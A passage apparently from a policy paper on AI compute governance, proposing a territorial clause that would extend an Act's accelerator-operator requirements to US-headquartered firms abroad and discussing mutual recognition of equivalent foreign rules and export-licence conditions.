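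Recognizing equivalent foreign rules would spare operators from building two systems. It would also give other governments a reason to adopt such rules, because their companies could then serve American developers. The agency should test the tools before granting recognition, because a country hoping to attract data centers might pass a strict law and never enforce it.

The territorial clause could read:

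> This Act applies to accelerators in the United States, and to accelerators abroad if the person that administers them, or that person's ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States. A developer with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States may not train a model on accelerators abroad with a combined total processing performance of 30 million or more unless the operators of those accelerators have the capabilities this Act requires. The agency may make those capabilities a condition of a license to export accelerators. It may accept equivalent capabilities required by foreign law.

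If the clusters in the table were above the floor, this clause would cover the operators of the first three. The Singaporean company would have to build the tools or lose its American customer. The Gulf developer would have to build them only if its chips needed a license and Commerce attached the condition. The Chinese developer would be outside the mandate unless its government agreed to impose one.
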